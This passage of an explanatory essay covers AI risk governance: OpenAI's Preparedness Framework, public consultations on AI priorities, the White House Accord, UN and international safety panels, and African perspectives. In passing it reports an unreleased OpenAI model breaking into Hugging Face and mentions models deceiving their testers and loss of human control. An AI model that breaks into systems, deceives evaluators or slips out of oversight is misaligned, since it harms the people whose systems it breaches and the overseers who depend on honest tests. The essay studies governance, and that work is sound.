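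Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. The tests for biological weapons cover every stage from the first idea to the release of the pathogen, including laboratory troubleshooting. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders. The group can ask for deeper studies and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.

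A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release, such as monitoring users or limiting access to trusted people. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing it. The advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

These rules can be expensive for the company. In August 2026 OpenAI suspected that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules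 after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. Under the framework, a harm outside the three categories cannot trigger a halt, however many people it affects.

The framework also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The protection people get from the framework therefore depends partly on what the least careful developer does.

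OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. It still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra in September, and its *Safety* page listed no replacement among posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, so the April 2025 version appears to be the latest one published. It is less clear who applies the framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists.

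### Five tests for a tracked risk

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can show how close a model is to making that harm possible.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
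- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the process has started.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm also equates deaths with money. Either two thousand deaths or $200 billion in losses would meet it, which implies about $100 million per death, five times the figure in the state laws. But the harm does not have to come from a single incident, so many small losses could in principle add up to a severe harm.

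The other tests make this unlikely. The 400,000 older job applicants in the earlier example lost a total of $2 billion, or 1% of $200 billion. Even if the losses were a hundred times larger, the risk would probably fail the "net new" test, because employers could already use software to reject people in 2021. It would also fail the last test if a court could order compensation. So a company may not have to track a harm even if it knows the harm is happening and can measure it.

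The last test makes sense because a company can watch for a slow harm after release and fix it by changing the model, whereas it cannot recall a pathogen. But this only works if someone is watching, and the framework's pre-release tests do not cover slow harms.

Requiring risks to be measurable can also exclude very large dangers. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which it studies but does not test in the same way. It expects nuclear weapons to pose a much more severe risk than radiological ones, but it cannot fully study their development without access to classified information. The company still trains its models to refuse to help with such weapons.

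In the same revision, OpenAI made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own, although nobody has yet suffered harm from it. OpenAI worries that AI research could speed up so much that people would not notice new dangers in time and might lose control of the system. Here the company is looking further ahead than most public institutions do. Because it can measure progress towards automated research, this long-term risk fits into the framework more easily than many present harms do.

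OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It handles less severe harms through other policies, including research on bias and on users' emotional well-being. This division is reasonable, since a team that tests for every harm may test poorly. However, the other policies lack the framework's public thresholds, so outsiders have less to hold the company to.

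### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The 2023 version also tracked persuasion. A model reached the Critical threshold if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its ban on using its products for political campaigning, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for state laws on labelling AI content.

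In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but does not think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. The original Critical threshold supports the objection, because a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could plausibly do severe harm, for example by persuading people to hand over their savings or start a riot. OpenAI's argument is stronger for ordinary propaganda, which existed long before AI and whose effects are hard to measure. The company could have kept persuasion as a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons.

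A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complied with legal requirements in California and the EU. Its contents list has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, but no separate tier for discrimination. Every signatory of the European Code must assess the four risks with tiers. European officials and drafters had therefore brought back persuasion, as part of harmful manipulation, after the company had dropped it.

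### Why most companies track the same risks

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats harm to Black people, reports that most other frameworks also concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most, for example, have no threshold that requires a company to act when its model disadvantages Black users in housing or employment.

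Part of the similarity comes from companies borrowing from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its five tests, and that it adopted a reporting system similar to Anthropic's. Borrowing saves time and makes companies' results easier to compare. It also makes the agreement among twelve companies weaker evidence for their shared list than if each had started from scratch.

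Silva identifies two exceptions. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and develops models, covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" in its framework, and an independent AI ethics committee must review such cases. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, covers harm from ordinary use without malicious intent, including discriminatory outcomes. Cohere's list may be wider because customers such as banks and employers can be sued if their software discriminates, whereas the makers of a general chatbot are further from the decision. The two frameworks show that a company can include discrimination alongside catastrophic risks.

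Silva also argues that frameworks influence which tests researchers build and which projects get funding. This could keep the lists of risks narrow, because a company can more easily conclude that racial harm in advanced models is not measurable if few people develop tests for it. To look for such a pattern, the study used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, but only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

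That last figure is less striking than it looks, because the study put each paper in only one class and defined "ethics", but not "safety", to include discrimination. Most papers on race would therefore have fallen outside safety anyway. Another result does not have this problem. Of the 254 papers focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers, so an engineer who follows the large technical conferences would see little of this work.

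### What 1,000 Americans put first

In June 2023, before OpenAI had a framework, an American non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran a process to find out how the public would rank AI risks. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would attend a discussion with participants and respond to the results.

For *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,000 people who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. A website showed them pairs of statements about what it would take to make AI safe, and they chose the one they preferred from each pair. They could also add their own statements. The site ranked the statements by how often participants chose them, so a score of 67 means roughly that participants chose a statement in two thirds of its comparisons.

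Pairwise voting makes people choose between good things, which ordinary surveys often don't. Almost everyone would tick both "prevent hate speech" and "regulate AI" if they could. But pairwise voting produces only a ranking. It doesn't show how much more someone cares about the first statement than the second, or how much they would give up for it.

The final list had 136 statements, of which CIP had written 92 and participants 44. All of the top five came from participants:

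| Statement, in short | Score |
|---|---|
| People understand AI and don't rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has controls for checking facts and detecting hate speech and violence | 64 |
| People use AI to help, not hurt | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and developers are open about how it works | 63 |

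CIP also sorted the statements into 15 categories. The top three, oversight, understanding and governance, concerned how to manage risks. The highest-ranked category of risk was misuse, which combined scams and misinformation with biological weapons. "Advanced AI", which included AI systems taking over, came sixth, two places above diversity and inclusion. So the result does not suggest that the public would simply have put discrimination ahead of the dangers that companies track. However, those last two categories contained only 10 and 14 statements, and their averages depend on how people happened to word the statements.

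The organisers had more influence over the result than the voting suggests. They removed duplicates and offensive statements, as well as any they could not act on, such as one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". Participants could rank ways to make AI safe but not vote to stop developing it. Unlike the mothers in Arnstein's playground example, who had not known their other options, one participant here suggested an alternative, but the organisers removed it.

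Six participants then joined a discussion with OpenAI. CIP had contacted the first few people who volunteered and checked that they were serious and available, so the six were not representative. One described how satellite navigation had stopped people from memorising routes and worried that AI would do the same to independent thinking. She said she saw herself "falling into that same trap".

CIP recommended, among other things, that companies develop tests for overreliance and monitor models' effects after release. In its published response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. The rest of the response mostly described work already under way, such as grants to ten teams for experiments on public input, and OpenAI named no specific change it had made because of the vote. Two months later it published its first framework, which did not track overreliance. The severity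 scale in the 2025 expert survey had a similar gap.

This was consultation by Arnstein's standard, and OpenAI kept its promise to reply. Anyone can use CIP's public report to compare the participants' priorities with the company's later choices. But CIP told participants when it recruited them that the process would inform decisions at leading AI companies, and it is hard to identify a decision that the process changed.

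### Public votes on chatbot rules

In 2023, Anthropic and CIP ran a different experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on statements proposing rules for a chatbot and could add their own. They marked each statement agree, disagree or pass instead of comparing pairs. Anthropic turned statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of written principles, and trained an experimental model on it.

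About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had already written. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. In 2024 Anthropic took a principle on disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution of its commercial model, Claude 3.

Participants' votes largely determined the experimental model's rules, but they had much less influence over the commercial model because Anthropic decided which result to use. Still, people with disabilities gained a specific principle from the experiment, while no one can show a comparable gain from the 2023 risk ranking.

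OpenAI ran a larger process in 2025. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the public document that describes the behaviour it wants. Most respondents agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of it where respondents disagreed. *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), from the AI news site LLMBase, puts agreement at 80% and mentions a change to the rules on political content.

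This was also consultation, though it led to changes in the rules. OpenAI wrote the document, designed the comparison, decided which disagreements to act on, and can revise the rules again at any time. NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* reported that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, in October 2026. Survey participants have no right to object if a later version reverses a change they brought about.

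Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, explain why such one-time processes may do little for participants. In their invented example, a Vietnamese activist labels photographs to help a company's image generator depict her culture accurately. The company pays her once and then charges her community for the improved product, while textbook publishers stop hiring Vietnamese advisers. The example is about images, not risk rankings, and they based it on their own experience without measuring how often such things happen. But survey participants are in a similar position when they improve a company's rules and have no further control over them.

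Anthropic's and OpenAI's public consultations also covered how a chatbot should answer, but not which capabilities should stop a release. The public has therefore had some influence over what a model says about politics, but hardly any over the thresholds in the safety frameworks. This is partly because most people lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a test for cyberattacks is any good. But they could judge whether a risk should have to threaten thousands of deaths to be included, or whether slow harms should count.

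A company that consults the public has to decide whom to invite. A sample that represents the whole population will contain few people who have lost a job or a benefit because of an AI system. Their concerns could easily rank low in a vote, even if the harm to each of them is serious.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on AI safety. The agreement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

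Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems unintentionally. OpenAI and other companies already tracked most of these risks. The listed dangers do not include persuasion or discrimination.

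Other executives attended the meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Every guest Hindustan Times names came from a technology company. Officials or companies may also have spoken to workers, consumer groups or civil rights organisations, but none of those groups signed the accord or has a role in its four layers. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards among themselves.

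According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord aims to give companies, customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". An outside auditor can help provide that confidence, particularly since companies have done much of their own testing until now. But the auditor's task is to check whether the controls work, so a company could pass with excellent controls against biological weapons and none against biased hiring. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method.

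The CIP process gave 1,000 people a chance to express their priorities but did not oblige OpenAI to adopt them. The accord commits six companies, at least morally, to specific controls without giving the public a similar chance. Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name possible members. According to the accord, its measures might later become law, and Congress could then hear from people outside the industry before deciding which risks the controls should cover.

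## Which countries are heard in international AI bodies

All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American, but people in nearly every country use their products or live with decisions that those products influence. Two international expert groups advise governments on the risks. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a British summit in 2023. The other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first findings in July 2026. Neither can order a company or a government to do anything. They have influence because they tell ministers, many of whom have few specialists of their own, which dangers to take seriously and how good the evidence is.

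### How experts get onto the two panels

The countries on the Safety Report's advisory panel are still drawn from those that attended the AI Safety Summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), each country at the summit could nominate one person, as could the UN. The EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now each have a nominee too. The rules call for a review of the membership after every summit, but all 29 countries on the 2026 panel attended the Bletchley summit, according to *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a news item from the Canadian research institute IISD. The United States had a nominee in July 2025 but is not on the 2026 panel, having declined to back that year's report.

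Governments have chosen people with very different jobs. The July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice includes a Chinese professor, an official from Kenya's technology ministry and Sony's chief technology officer, whom Japan nominated.

These nominees comment on drafts but do not write the report. The 2024 rules let the chair, Yoshua Bengio, decide its scope, writers and final wording. A nominee who still disagrees at the end can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers, none of them with a listed institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Some African organisations, including the African Centre for Technology Studies, did review drafts. The staff who manage the work come from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, a research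 institute in Quebec.

The UN chose the members of its AI panel through an open competition. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required the Secretary-General to publish a call for candidates and recommend 40 for the Assembly to appoint, considering expertise and balance across regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the UN's digital office and two UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

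| UN regional group | Countries with a nominee on the Safety Report's 2026 panel | Members of the UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 (10%) | 8 (20%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 9 (31%) | 10 (25%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Eastern Europe | 1 (3%) | 3 (8%) |
| Western Europe and others, including North America and Australia | 13 (45%) | 15 (38%) |

Africa has a fifth of the UN panel's members, but 28% of the UN's member states (54 of 193). Its share of the panel is about double its share of the Safety Report's nominating countries, and far higher than its share of the survey of 272 experts, which recorded two from Africa.

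The UN lists each member's country but not their workplace, and a researcher from Senegal or Iran may have worked abroad for years. According to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, the positions are also unpaid, which favours people whose employers can spare them.

The Safety Report and the UN panel have several people in common. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Safety Report, is also on the UN panel, as are two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany. Agreement between the two groups' reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate teams would be.

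### What the two reports put first

The Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, and its 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 one. Bengio and his team dropped its coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and kept what they call "emerging risks", which arise from the most advanced AI capabilities. They argue that policymakers need the most help with these risks because scientific understanding of them is weakest. They also point out that other bodies, including the UN panel, examine the wider effects on society.

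The UN panel has a broader mandate, covering AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. But the General Assembly limited it to civilian uses, so people who face AI-guided weapons cannot expect the panel to examine those weapons. Neither panel may tell governments what policies to adopt.

Neither report ranks its risks by number, so their order is only a rough guide to their priority. The report by Bengio and others starts with malicious use, covering first fake content for fraud, blackmail and sexual abuse, then manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions come next, from unreliable answers to loss of control. The report ends with jobs and human autonomy, including the worry that people who rely on AI may lose the habit of critical thinking.

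The executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also begins with sexual abuse material and deepfakes, which the panel says mostly harm women and children. It then lists severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal, that researchers have linked to chatbots agreeing with whatever users believe. After misinformation and cyberattacks, it covers possible catastrophes, such as novices using AI to cause mass harm or highly autonomous systems that people cannot reliably control. The panel then treats inequality between countries as a separate risk. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%.

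The two reports order the risks more similarly than their memberships might suggest. Both start with harms that already have victims, and both treat loss of control as a serious risk. They differ more in what they leave out. The Safety Report has no chapter on discrimination or on who owns the technology.

Dividing the work this way is sensible if the UN panel can do its share. The Safety Report has already appeared in two full editions, while the panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Until then, governments have a detailed assessment of biological risk but only a preliminary one of the harms that the Safety Report left to the panel.

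### Why the United States voted against the UN panel

The General Assembly agreed to create the panel in August 2025 without a vote. On 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list of 40 names. The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

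The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle new technology. The Inquirer also quotes her as refusing to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and as calling the selection of members "nontransparent".

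The complaint about regulation does not fit the panel's mandate, which allows it only to assess existing research. The complaint about the selection is more reasonable. The UN had published its criteria, but governments received one list and voted on it as a whole. Ukraine objected only to the Russian expert, citing what it called close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. It could express this only by abstaining on all 40 members, even though it joined a European statement welcoming the panel. Britain voted yes but asked the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and settle disagreements.

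Two Americans serve on the panel despite their government's vote, since members do not represent states. The vote could matter more for the panel's access to evidence, because American companies build many of the most advanced models and the panel has no power to demand information from them.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits started with a narrow agenda. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy, but emphasized the "frontier", meaning the most capable models and the dangers of misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) traces how the agenda changed. The meetings at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris dealt with frontier risks, safety research, networks of safety bodies and, increasingly, AI in the public interest. In February 2026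 the summit moved to New Delhi, the first host outside the rich world, under the name AI Impact Summit. Its declaration concentrated on access to AI and computing infrastructure, national sovereignty and innovation that suits local needs.

More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, about three times as many as attended the Bletchley summit. The United States signed it in the same month that it voted against the UN panel. The declaration is voluntary and sets up no UN body, which may explain why the United States supported it but not the panel. Hickok and colleagues add that the White House and American companies now use the language of sovereignty to promote American products over Chinese ones.

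The new emphasis reflects how unevenly people use AI. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses it in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to their report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, wrote that safety and security remain critical. He added that for India and the Global South, the poorer countries of those regions, safety also depends on inclusion, capable institutions and fair access to data and computing power.

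Access to AI is hard to fit into a ranking of risks because expected harm measures what people lose when an AI system fails or someone misuses it, not what they miss when a useful system never reaches them. If an AI tool could detect breast cancer earlier but a country cannot afford it, the resulting deaths will not appear in any list of AI harms. A government that puts access first may therefore be counting lives as carefully as one that puts bioweapons first.

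Campaigners had more opportunities to speak in New Delhi than at Bletchley. India set up working groups before the summit, put civil society sessions on the official programme and let the public attend. But Hickok and colleagues found little connection between those sessions and the declaration, which does not address human rights or provide a way to track whether governments keep their promises. The organisers also kept civil society groups out on the day the Indian prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", because such groups are increasingly invited to speak but remain largely excluded from setting the agenda and making decisions. This level of involvement matches what Arnstein calls consultation.

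Hickok and colleagues helped to organise a large side event in New Delhi, so they have an interest in a bigger role for groups like theirs, but their point about continuity doesn't depend on it. The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host designs the process again. An organisation that won a place in India has to start over for the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, which will cost many groups from poorer countries more to reach.

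### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN offers a more permanent forum. The resolution that created the scientific panel also set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had promised both in September 2024 in the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement that also contains commitments to future generations.

Every UN member state could take part in the 2026 UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as could companies, researchers and civil society. Raman Jit Singh Chima, a campaigner from the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of internet groups, spoke in the part of the programme meant for senior government figures. He told delegates that the world was rushing into AI governance before it had got internet governance right (Chima 2026, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue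 on AI Governance 2026*). Attendance still costs money, and the resolution only encourages donors to help participants from developing countries with travel.

By design, the Dialogue made no binding decisions. Under its rules, the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, write a summary. The next co-chairs are to hold talks between governments in New York in 2027 on "common understandings" about priorities, and the General Assembly can then decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel. A country that raised a harm in Geneva could hope to see it in the summary, but no one was required to act on it.

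UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by saying that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", a remark that Chagas (2026), in *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, reproduces. Delegates from developing countries agreed. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, reports what three of them said in the session on safety:

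- **Pakistan:** a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards.
- **South Africa:** the rules need to reflect conditions in developing countries.
- **Costa Rica:** the places with the AI infrastructure also produce most of the evidence about its risks.

These speakers wanted a part in writing the standards and the means to collect their own evidence. They did not ask the meeting to rank one danger above another. When the General Assembly created the panel, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China, had similarly asked for help building expertise and for meaningful participation.

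Campaigners from the same regions went further than the governments. In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, the Forum and the Global South Alliance called for publicly owned computing power that the whole world could use and an end to "AI extractivism", by which they mean using poorer countries' minerals, water and cheap labour to build other people's AI. They also wanted to apply the principle from climate agreements that all countries share responsibility but richer ones carry more of it.

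The official framing of the safety session left little room for such demands. According to Orembo, that framing centered on interoperability, or making different countries' rules compatible. This assumes governments already agree on what safety means.

### Risks in a model and risks in its use

Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy. In the same essay she separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving its testers or helping someone make a pathogen. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses the system on people, and include discrimination, surveillance and automated decisions that nobody can challenge. Orembo calls model risks legitimate concerns, but argues that safety institutes test for them and largely miss deployment risks.

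One of her examples is credit scoring that shuts out informal workers. In an invented case, a lender's model has passed every test for weapons, hacking and deception, but it rejects anyone without payslips or bank records. In one country, 5 of every 100 people who could repay a loan lack such records. In another, where most people earn their living in cash, 70 of every 100 do. The model wrongly rejects 14 times as large a share of reliable borrowers in the second country, and no laboratory test of its abilities would reveal this difference.

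Countries differ both in how many wrong decisions people face and in what people can do about them. Orembo points out that many safety measures assume working courts, a data protection authority with real powers and journalists who can expose failures. Suppose a company publishes a report admitting that its welfare software makes mistakes. Where those institutions exist, a family refused benefits can take the report to a lawyer or a newspaper. In a country with no appeals process, the family learns that the software is unreliable but still gets no money.

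The distinction between deployment risks and model risks is not always clear. Orembo also cites a case from the UN panel's report in which translation software rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". People could die if a clinic used the software, but the mistake was in the model, and a tester who spoke the language could have found it before release. Some harms that look like deployment risks are therefore model risks that nobody tested for in the right place. Addressing them requires testing in more languages, whereas the credit example requires different lending rules or a right to appeal.

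Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, because few African countries could staff one alone. The institute could test imported systems in African languages, though it could not by itself give anyone a right to appeal.

### Why dangerous models also threaten poorer countries

A month before Orembo's essay, three specialists writing from Asia argued against leaving catastrophic risk to rich countries. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) made many of the same complaints as Orembo about who sets the agenda, but rejected the idea that extreme dangers are a speculative worry for "a handful of wealthy governments", AI companies and northern research institutes. They wanted the Dialogue to create a permanent group on such risks, with balanced regional membership and the power to commission its own technical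 studies.

Orembo's own observations about weak institutions support them. A country with few security specialists would struggle to stop an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals, and one with few laboratories would be slow to notice an engineered disease. If a cyberattack cuts the power in a place where the supply is already unreliable, fewer clinics will have a backup. The lack of staff and money, which makes a wrongful refusal hard to correct, would also make a catastrophe deadlier.

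But the two kinds of risk need different remedies. If a developer trains its model to refuse to help with pathogens, that safeguard is present wherever the model is used, and people in Zambia benefit even if nobody from Zambia took part in the tests. Each country has to create its own right to appeal against a welfare decision, because that right does not come with the software. Poorer countries can therefore gain a good deal from foreign work on catastrophic risk, but much less from foreign work on deployment.

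This protection has limits. Bengio and colleagues note that users can more easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The safeguards may also fail in Hausa or Amharic if the testers never try dangerous requests in those languages. A government that isn't represented among the testers cannot easily ask them to check its languages.

### What African governments say they want

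Advocates for Africa tend to say that the continent faces different AI risks from those on the international agenda. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (July 2026), Iluobe and Selvan compared this claim with what African governments publish. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026, issued by ten countries and the African Union. They also read the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union's own strategy.

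They rated each set of documents on tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. They also sorted safety concerns into "proximate" and "structural" risks. Proximate risks come from existing systems and include disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. Structural risks are longer-term and include power concentrated in a few companies or states, weaker democratic control and advanced systems with harmful goals.

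All 13 national strategies placed a high emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more:

| Country | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ghana, Rwanda | Medium to high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |
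| Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not in the sample |
| Uganda | Not in the sample | Low |

Ethiopia's AI strategy discusses safety at some length, but Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in a 2026 speech, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

When governments did discuss risks, they focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or the most advanced models. They consider this omission a mistake, because today's choices of suppliers and standards will be hard to reverse.

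Their evidence is useful but limited. Two researchers made the ratings by judgement, and they do not report how often separate readers would have agreed. They left out some material because of its language and considered only statements mainly about AI. Most African countries have no AI strategy, so the sample covers the governments most interested in AI. Governments also tend to promise more in their strategies than their ministries can do. The results also depend on where the researchers drew the line between the two groups of risks. Kenya's strategy warns about "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which sounds much like concentrated power, yet the researchers discuss it among the near-term concerns. Neither group explicitly includes biological weapons, so readers can learn little from the ratings about how seriously these governments take that danger.

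With those limits, the study supports the advocates only in part. African governments write more about harms from existing systems than about future ones, as Orembo's account would suggest. But their first priority is growth, and six of the 13 strategies contain little about safety of any kind. Dependence on foreign technology is a main concern for advocates and several delegates in Geneva, but it hardly features in the documents. Governments may play it down at home to attract investment while raising it abroad to seek concessions.

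A shortage of money explains some of this. A minister who must choose between an AI auditor and an electricity line has good reasons to choose the line. Iluobe and Selvan accept this but do not think lack of money explains everything, since disinformation and surveillance are already problems in these countries. They suggest that large technology companies also influence what governments treat as a priority.

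Disinformation may also get attention because it affects politicians directly. Iluobe and Selvan observe that deepfakes often target them. A trader who deals in cash and is rejected by a credit model has no comparable way to get ministers' attention.

### Who speaks for the people refused

A government at an international meeting does not necessarily speak for its poorest citizens, and sometimes it causes their problems. A ministry can send a delegate to Geneva while running a welfare system without appeals, or a digital identity scheme that people cannot refuse. The families it turns away have no seat of their own, and their interests may conflict with the delegate's. More seats for African or Asian states would correct an imbalance between countries, but these families would still have no seat.

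Places for civil society help only some of these people. Chagas writes that the Dialogue reaches organisations with the staff and money for international meetings. It does not naturally reach a quilombola community in Rio de Janeiro, whose members descend from people who escaped slavery and who associate AI with surveillance. It also does not naturally reach low-income families in Albuquerque, who learn about technology at the local library. The United States has more AI computing power than any other country, so living in a powerful state does not guarantee that poorer citizens will be heard.

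Chagas recommends working through people whom such communities already trust, such as teachers, health workers and local leaders, and paying for this work. The essay acknowledges that local leaders may not represent their communities, which have their own disputes over who may speak for them. A two-day UN meeting is unlikely to settle those disputes. A city testing welfare software on its own residents has a better chance, because it knows who they are and can ask them first.

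## Welfare recipients and Amsterdam's fraud-risk model

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national tax authority had used an algorithm to pick out parents who might be cheating on childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and in 2021 the government resigned. Amnesty International (2023) says the algorithm was discriminatory and was one of the causes of the scandal.

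Amsterdam started designing its own system, Smart Check, in the same year. Officials knew this history and wanted to show that a city could use such software fairly. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), draws on several versions of the model and on data that the city agreed to release.

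Amsterdam had good reasons to want to change how it checked welfare applications for fraud. It had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated gender, education, parenthood and neighbourhood as signs of risk. By 2019 caseworkers read every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy, accepted that this could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people".

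### What the model predicted

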